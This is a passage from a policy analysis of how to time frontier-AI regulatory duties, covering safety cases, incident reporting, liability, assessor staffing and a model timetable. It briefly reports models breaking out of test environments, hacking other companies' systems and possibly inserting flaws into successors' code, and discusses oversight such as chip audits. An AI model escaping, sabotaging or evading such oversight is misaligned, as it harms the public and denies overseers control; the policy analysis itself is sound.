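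Claims about competition are also harder to check than claims about shortages. A device maker can list the products it will withdraw and the patients who use them, but nobody can measure what a country loses when a model is released two months late, and some of the evidence about foreign progress may be secret. A threatened shortage becomes convincing only when a deadline is close, whereas companies can make the competition argument at any time, so a legislature would face requests for delay from the day it passed the law.

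### Models that nobody sells

Pre-market duties take effect when a company sells a product. An insulin pump harms no patients while it is in its maker's laboratory, so the duty can start at sale. But a frontier model can do damage before its release, for example by breaking out of a test environment or inserting flaws into its successor's code. Jacobs said that models have already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

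Incidents like these have led campaigners to ask for earlier checks. In a September 2026 open letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They complained that companies had not been fully open about loss of control over unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act would require testing for both kinds of deployment. California asks for less, requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

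A duty tied to internal use needs a different trigger, and none is obvious. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, and engineers try them out. A law could apply from the first use by anyone, but that would require safety cases for versions that last only a week. It could instead apply to use by more than a set number of employees, or to use with access to the company's own code, but then a small team could work with a dangerous model for months without triggering the duty. An agency might need a year or more to write and defend such a definition. The lack of a definition in force has already delayed the AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems.

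If the law covered only sales, its start date would be easier to keep, partly because a developer waiting for approval could still use the model internally and would lose sales but not research time. The duty would then take effect on time, but it would miss some of the most serious risks because it would not cover internal use.

### What favours a punctual start

Few companies would have to comply. Representative Scott Franklin, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, said it focused on a "handful of companies", and the White House accord has six signatories. A regulator could follow each company's progress, as Britain's offshore regulator did. The Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, applied to thousands of small manufacturers, many of which learned late what they had to submit.

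A small group also has good reasons to prepare. Suppose that it costs a developer $20 million to write its first safety case, and that it would lose $500 million if it missed the deadline and had to hold back a new model for three months. In the earlier model of deadlines, a company prepares when the chance that the deadline will hold is greater than the cost divided by the loss:

$20 million ÷ $500 million = 4%

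It would therefore prepare even if it thought postponement very likely. But preparing doesn't stop a company from lobbying, and six wealthy companies can agree on a common position far more easily than thousands of device makers. If two of the six announced that they couldn't meet the deadline, legislators might treat that as evidence of a general problem.

Much of the drafting is already done. Developers that follow the EU's code have been writing model reports since 2025, and the voluntary frameworks have led to internal reviews of safeguards. An American law that accepted a similar document would add little to their work before the start date. The offshore regulator's "exemplar" cases helped that industry correct shared mistakes at once, and published model reports could do the same for AI developers, though companies may want to keep the useful parts secret.

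Public concern has also risen sharply since September 2026, after a summer of incidents and whistleblower accounts. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Hashim and colleagues see the December bills as a marked change from the vague statements of earlier months. None of these bills would override stronger state laws, so developers would still be subject to state rules if a federal duty were postponed.

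Concern does not automatically become law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After a law passes, concern also has to last through the transition period. The offshore acceptance deadline held more than seven years after the Piper Alpha explosion, but a disaster on that scale is hard to forget. Under the SAFE AI Act as drafted, legislators might have to defend a 2029 start date by pointing to 2026 incidents that most voters had only read about.

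## Designing duties that bind on time

A legislature worried about missed deadlines could leave out pre-market approval and rely on runtime duties. Incident reporting, for example, is easier to start because it needs few rules and no assessors. But it mostly helps after something has gone wrong, so it suits harms that people notice quickly and that a company can stop and compensate for.

### When to regulate in advance

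The legal economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety regulation with liability, a company's obligation to compensate victims after an accident. The article, which the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984, identifies four conditions that decide which works better:

| Condition | Liability does better if | Regulation does better if | Frontier AI |
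|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than the regulator | The regulator understands it better | Developers know more |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for the harm | The harm could exceed its assets | An epidemic or a large cyberattack could exceed them |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | They often can't | Victims may never learn which model an attacker used |
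| Administrative cost | Supervising everyone costs more than occasional lawsuits | Supervision is cheap | There are only about six developers to supervise |

A developer's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. If a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the public's expected loss is $5 billion. The developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $200 million. It would turn down a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though this would save the public five times the safeguard's cost. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such liability strengthens the incentive to prevent moderate harms, but not harms larger than the developer can pay for.

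Harm that nobody can trace weakens liability further. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if a company pays for only one harm in ten, courts would have to award ten times the damage to give it the right incentive. Raising awards this way won't work for a developer that couldn't pay for the harm even once.

Shavell compares liability with regulation. Runtime duties are a kind of regulation, so his comparison does not exactly match the one between runtime and pre-market duties. But runtime duties share liability's main weakness, because a recall order comes too late for the first victims and a company can't pay more in fines than it has.

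Developers know more than regulators, which is the one condition that favours liability. It is also a good reason to choose a safety case over detailed rules, because the developer has to write the argument and the regulator only has to find its weak points. Liability can still apply alongside a safety case. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators know too little and companies may avoid paying damages.

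### Three million uses

A clean record says less about rare failures than most people expect. If each use of a system fails with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, n uses without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 failure-free uses show only that the rate is below about 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million failure-free uses.

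*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

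In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher who worked on the same problem objected that engineers already have some confidence in a car before it reaches the road, because they have taken many precautions. The useful question is therefore how much each clean mile adds to that confidence. The researcher also accepted that the calculation assumes unchanging conditions, which is normally wrong. For AI models, the first point is a reason to examine how a developer built its model. The second means that even three million clean uses may reveal little about how safe the model will be next month, after the developer has updated it and attackers have found new methods.

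The rule is more demanding than a popular model's total traffic suggests, because ordinary requests don't test whether the model would help someone build a weapon. A model that answers 100 million requests a day passes three million in about 43 minutes. But if one request in 100,000 comes from a person trying to do serious harm, the model receives only 1,000 such attempts a day, and reaching three million takes more than eight years. A model that is its developer's newest for 73 days would receive 73,000. Even if none succeeded and the developer spotted every one, it could only show that the success rate was below about one in 24,000.

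People can tolerate learning this way about a music player that crashes, because its maker can fix it, but if the failure is a released pathogen, the first evidence from use is the disaster itself.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Runtime duties also depend on people reporting what they see. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. Nearly a third missed the 30-day limit or had missing or invalid dates, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Of all the reports, 13.6% were known to be late, and more than two-thirds of those came over six months after the manufacturer learned of the problem. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's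 *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*, so a few inspections might fix much of the lateness.

Unreported harms are a bigger problem. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median study found that 94% of harmful drug reactions went unreported. Severe reactions aren't reliably reported either. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of health workers had come across a harmful event involving a medical device and about 17% had ever reported one, though the studies varied widely.

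These figures mostly concern doctors and nurses, many of whom report voluntarily, while manufacturers have a legal duty. But a manufacturer can report only what it hears about. If each incident has a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance that it has heard of at least one after ten incidents is

1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 0.46

It would take 49 incidents to raise that chance to 95%.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs, so it should notice more problems than a drug company does, but nobody holds the logs of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. The developer also has a reason not to look too hard, and outsiders may not find out if it doesn't. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and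 the attorney general's suspicions. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for authorities to search routine health records instead of waiting for reports. An AI regulator could similarly search samples of developers' logs.

### Separate dates and definitions for runtime duties

The AI Act's monitoring duties slipped because they relied on a definition in the chapter that the legislature postponed. Drafters can prevent this by giving incident reporting its own definitions and start date, so that amending the pre-market chapter doesn't affect it. The details can be rough at first, since there is no single correct time limit to wait for. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists limits for makers to report a death linked to a medical device that range from 24 hours in China to 30 days in the United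 States.

An early definition may be too narrow, which lets companies lawfully stay silent, or too broad, which makes serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Data protection authorities have had the second problem with breach notices. The regulator needs the power to correct the definition while the duty continues to apply.

### Filing first, approval later

If a pre-market duty has a filing date and a later approval date, a shortage of assessors can delay only the approval. The regulator can also see from the filings how much work is coming, as Britain's offshore regulator did. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a similar sequence for frontier AI. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run, then submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. In time they might have to wait for permission,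 as organisers of rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Belfield expects the early stages to add little work because companies plan and check such runs anyway.

A filing duty makes it easier for politicians to justify postponing the approval requirement when companies ask them to. The original law should therefore set the dates for both filing and approval, so that neither duty depends on an agency to bring it into force.

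### New models first, with an end date for old ones

Applying a duty to new products first reduces the risk of shortages, because customers can keep using the old ones. This approach worked for car cybersecurity. But AI developers may rush to release models just before the start date, and may be tempted to call every later model an update of an old one.

Ending the exemption for older models after a short period, such as six months, removes most of the benefit of rushing to release a model before the duty starts. The end date can't be enforced on a model whose weights are public, so the duty to file a safety case should start earlier for those models.

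### Extra time for finished work

An extension that every company gets rewards those that waited and makes the next deadline less believable. If only companies with a complete safety case on file can get an extension, the rest know their deadline will hold and have a reason to prepare. The condition has to be finished work, because filing an application, as the EU's 2023 extension for medical devices required, takes little effort.

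The extension can equal the delay the regulator caused. If the regulator takes 14 weeks over a review that should take eight, the developer can keep its older model on sale for six more weeks, but it gets no extra time if it takes six weeks to answer a question. The two sides will argue about who caused which delay, so the regulator needs a log of who held each file and when. Most EU notified bodies lack such a log.

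### A fallback for each missing piece

In the earlier example of certification, five steps that each had an 80% chance of being on time left only a 33% chance that all of them would be. Suppose that each step has a substitute which also has an 80% chance of being ready. A step is then late only if both fail, which happens 4% of the time if they are independent, and the chance that the whole chain is on time rises to

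0.96^5 ≈ 0.82

The real gain would be smaller, because whatever delays a standard often delays its substitute too.

If criteria are missing, an annex in the law itself could replace them. Ziosi and colleagues organise their survey of frontier AI by the stages of general risk-management standards: planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks. An annex could require a safety case to cover each stage and to list foreseeable misuses of the model, which most organisations still don't do systematically. If private assessors are missing, government evaluators could stand in for them.

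The EU's fallback, common specifications, depends on the Commission deciding to write them, so it can also be late. An annex that applies automatically on a fixed date avoids this. The annex should expire after a couple of years, because companies will prefer a vague annex to a precise standard and may be slow to help write the standard.

### When the regulator misses its own deadline

If a regulator hasn't decided in time, the law can treat its silence as approval or as refusal. Approval by default, as in the American chemicals law before 2016, prevents a queue but lets a legislature weaken the duty by cutting the regulator's budget. Refusal by default, as for new high-rise buildings in England, keeps the protection, but the companies left waiting will press to have the duty postponed.

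A law could set the default for missed deadlines according to the risk of the release. Suppose a regulator reviews 12 newly trained models and 18 small updates a year and misses the deadline for 30% of each. If a missed deadline counts as refusal for new models and approval for updates, about four models wait and about five updates go out unexamined. The clock should start only once the file is complete, because otherwise either default invites abuse.

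According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a release would go ahead under Anthropic's draft bill unless the government acted to stop it. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of great harm would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

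### Paying assessors before files arrive

Notified bodies are funded by fees, which may be why they cut staff after the EU extended the medical device deadlines. A fixed annual levy on developers would avoid this. Raising the 16 assessors estimated earlier to 24 would cover absences and busy months. At $500,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year, or $2 million for each of six developers. If the levy stays due when the legislature postpones the duty, the regulator keeps its staff and developers save less from the delay.

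Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, Bot Mutiny reports. That would stop a developer from paying for a pass, but the developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator the next year, and evaluators would still lose income whenever they had less work. A regulator funded by a levy on six companies may hesitate to offend them, though collecting the levy through the treasury would help a little.

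### Certifying the process for small changes

AI developers could update their models under a certified procedure, as carmakers do with their software. Belfield expected each frontier developer to train a new model only once or twice a year, and other releases would mostly be updates. With 12 newly trained models at 24 assessor-weeks each and 18 updates at six weeks each, the yearly work falls from 720 assessor-weeks to

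12 × 24 + 18 × 6 = 396

That is enough for about nine assessors instead of 16.

A company can abuse an audited procedure, as the French breast implant maker did, so the regulator also has to examine some updates without warning. It should judge whether an update is small by testing what the model can do.

### Inspection powers from the first day

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act seems to have started fifteen months before most of the powers to enforce it. A law can avoid this gap by giving inspectors access to documents, logs and staff as soon as it enters into force. Early access also makes the later deadline easier to keep, because inspectors can see which companies are preparing while there is still time to act, and the legislature can check companies' claims that they need longer.

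A regulator needs staff to use its powers, and companies may go to court to protect trade secrets. It is better for a regulator to start with ten inspectors than with wide powers and a plan to recruit.

### A model timetable

A law covering six developers that each release five models a year could combine these choices. The months count from the day the law enters into force.

| Month | Step |
|---|---|
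| 0 | The law defines covered developers, models and incidents. The regulator gets inspection powers, an emergency power to halt a model, and three years of funding |
| 1 | Developers register and list the models they are selling, using internally and training |
| 2 | The regulator opens a secure mailbox for incident reports |
| 3 | Incident reporting starts for all covered models, old and new |
| 4 | The regulator publishes criteria for safety cases, or the annex applies |
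| 6 | Each developer files a safety case for its most capable model, and must from now on file one before publishing any covered model's weights |
| 7–11 | Assessors examine the six cases and publish the common faults |
| 12 | Developers must file a safety case before releasing a new model or using it widely inside the company |
| 13–15 | Developers apply for certificates for their update procedures, two a month |
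| 17 | The regulator decides the last of these applications and publishes its number of assessors and open files |
| 18 | New models need approval before release |
| 24 | Older models need approval to stay on sale |

Examining six safety cases in months 7 to 11 would take about eight assessors. In months 13 to 17, the certificates would take about ten assessors, at 30 assessor-weeks per procedure, and checking one in five of the newly filed cases would take three more. The regulator should therefore have its 24 assessors by month 12, well before the approval duty starts.

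Reporting starts first because it depends only on the law's own definitions and an address for receiving reports. The approval duty still depends on a chain of steps, but the annex applies if the criteria are late, and both sides learn from the six early cases how the criteria work in practice. Assessors have files to work on from month 6, which avoids the rush that England's Building Safety Regulator faced. Old models create little pressure to delay the final date, since most developers would have replaced them by month 24.

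It is harder to stop companies from expecting a delay. A developer with no safety case on file by month 6 would be publicly breaking the law a year before approval starts, so a late claim that it isn't ready would be less convincing. But six companies that filed on time could still jointly ask for approval to start later.

The timetable does not address the argument from competition with China, and it does little to protect the duties from a change of government. If Congress enacted it on 1 July 2027, approval would start on 1 January 2029, weeks before a new presidential term and on the same date as under the SAFE AI Act draft. But a new administration would inherit a regulator that had already received incident reports for 15 months and safety cases for a year, which it would not under the draft. A lawsuit could also stop the whole law, as one stopped the FDA's rule on laboratory tests.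 Congress could keep the same argument from succeeding by giving the agency explicit authority, and could limit the damage with a clause that keeps each duty in force if a court strikes down another.

### Models in use inside the company

For wide internal use, the timetable requires only a filing, because waiting for approval would slow a company's own research. If developers had to file one week before wide internal use, the total delay over five model generations would be at most five weeks instead of 40. During that week the regulator could ask questions, and in an emergency it could halt the model. A filing duty is much weaker than an approval requirement, but it is also less likely to be postponed or to drive research abroad.

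The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. A legal duty based on this advice would have to define "broad". It could mean use by more than 50 employees, or any use in which the model can change the company's code without a person checking each change. The second test matters more, because three engineers with such a model could do more damage than a thousand employees who use it to draft emails. Developers could stay just under either limit, so inspectors would need records of who used which version.

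A regulator could also monitor training directly. Belfield proposes regular, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be running undeclared training. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing. Belfield also suggests allowing only compliant companies to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, which would give a regulator leverage over models that are not sold. The approach depends on computing power remaining the main driver of progress, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken it.

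The SAFE AI Act draft would do more than require filings. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The center could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These would be runtime duties on research, and their definitions would be at least as hard to write as the criteria for a safety case.

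### Would approval ever arrive?

Critics of starting with runtime duties can point to Colorado, where the legislature kept most of the duties to explain decisions and dropped the impact assessments. Once reports are coming in, a government can say that it already regulates AI, and the pressure to impose the remaining duties fades.

This would get worse if the regulator heard of no catastrophe in the 18 months before approval started, because opponents would then call the approval duty unnecessary. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 18 months without a reported catastrophe can't rule out a rate as high as 15% a month, even if every catastrophe would have been reported.

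The law can make abandoning pre-market approval more visible and less rewarding for developers. If the legislature postponed the approval date, a clause could automatically lengthen the notice period for filings from one week to eight, so that developers gained little from the delay. A later legislature could repeal that clause too, but only by voting openly for less protection. Holding back incident reporting until approval is ready would not make approval come sooner, and it would leave the public without either in the meantime.

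### Filings that nobody reads

Chemicals registration supports the second worry, since many files turned out to be incomplete when ECHA checked them. California's frontier law has the same weakness. ARI notes that developers send the state their assessments of risks from internal use privately, so outsiders can't check those either. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is small compared with the value of releasing a model on time.

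Random checks work well when there are few companies. If the regulator examines one filing in five, chosen at random, a developer with five filings a year has a 33% chance of avoiding all checks in one year and an 11% chance over two. The penalty for a misleading filing also has to be large enough to deter developers, such as losing the right to use the faster procedure for updates.

Even a filing that no official reads has some value, because it records what a company believed at the time and investigators can compare that with what happened later. Ziosi describes California's law as a way of producing evidence while experts still disagree about the right rules. Acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, but waiting leaves people exposed. A legislature can partly address this problem by setting firm dates and letting the regulator revise the criteria each year.

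### Useful products kept off the market

Firm deadlines sometimes block useful products, as the EU's original 2024 date for medical devices would have done. In such cases, a law can exempt named products that have no substitute, giving each exemption an expiry date and a published reason. Exempting them this way is a much narrower change than moving the date for everybody.

Pre-market review usually delays a frontier model by weeks, but even that can matter. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital's security team would want access to it before criminals get a similar one. The regulator could let the developer give the new model to a limited number of vetted users during the review, and developers could shorten the wait by submitting a near-final version early. If assessors started four weeks before training ended, the delay after training would fall from eight weeks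 to about four, provided they also checked the last changes.

Limited releases tend to grow, so the regulator would have to cap the number of users in advance. If a model's safeguards have failed in testing, the regulator should allow no early users, and the developer would lose sales until it repaired the safeguards.
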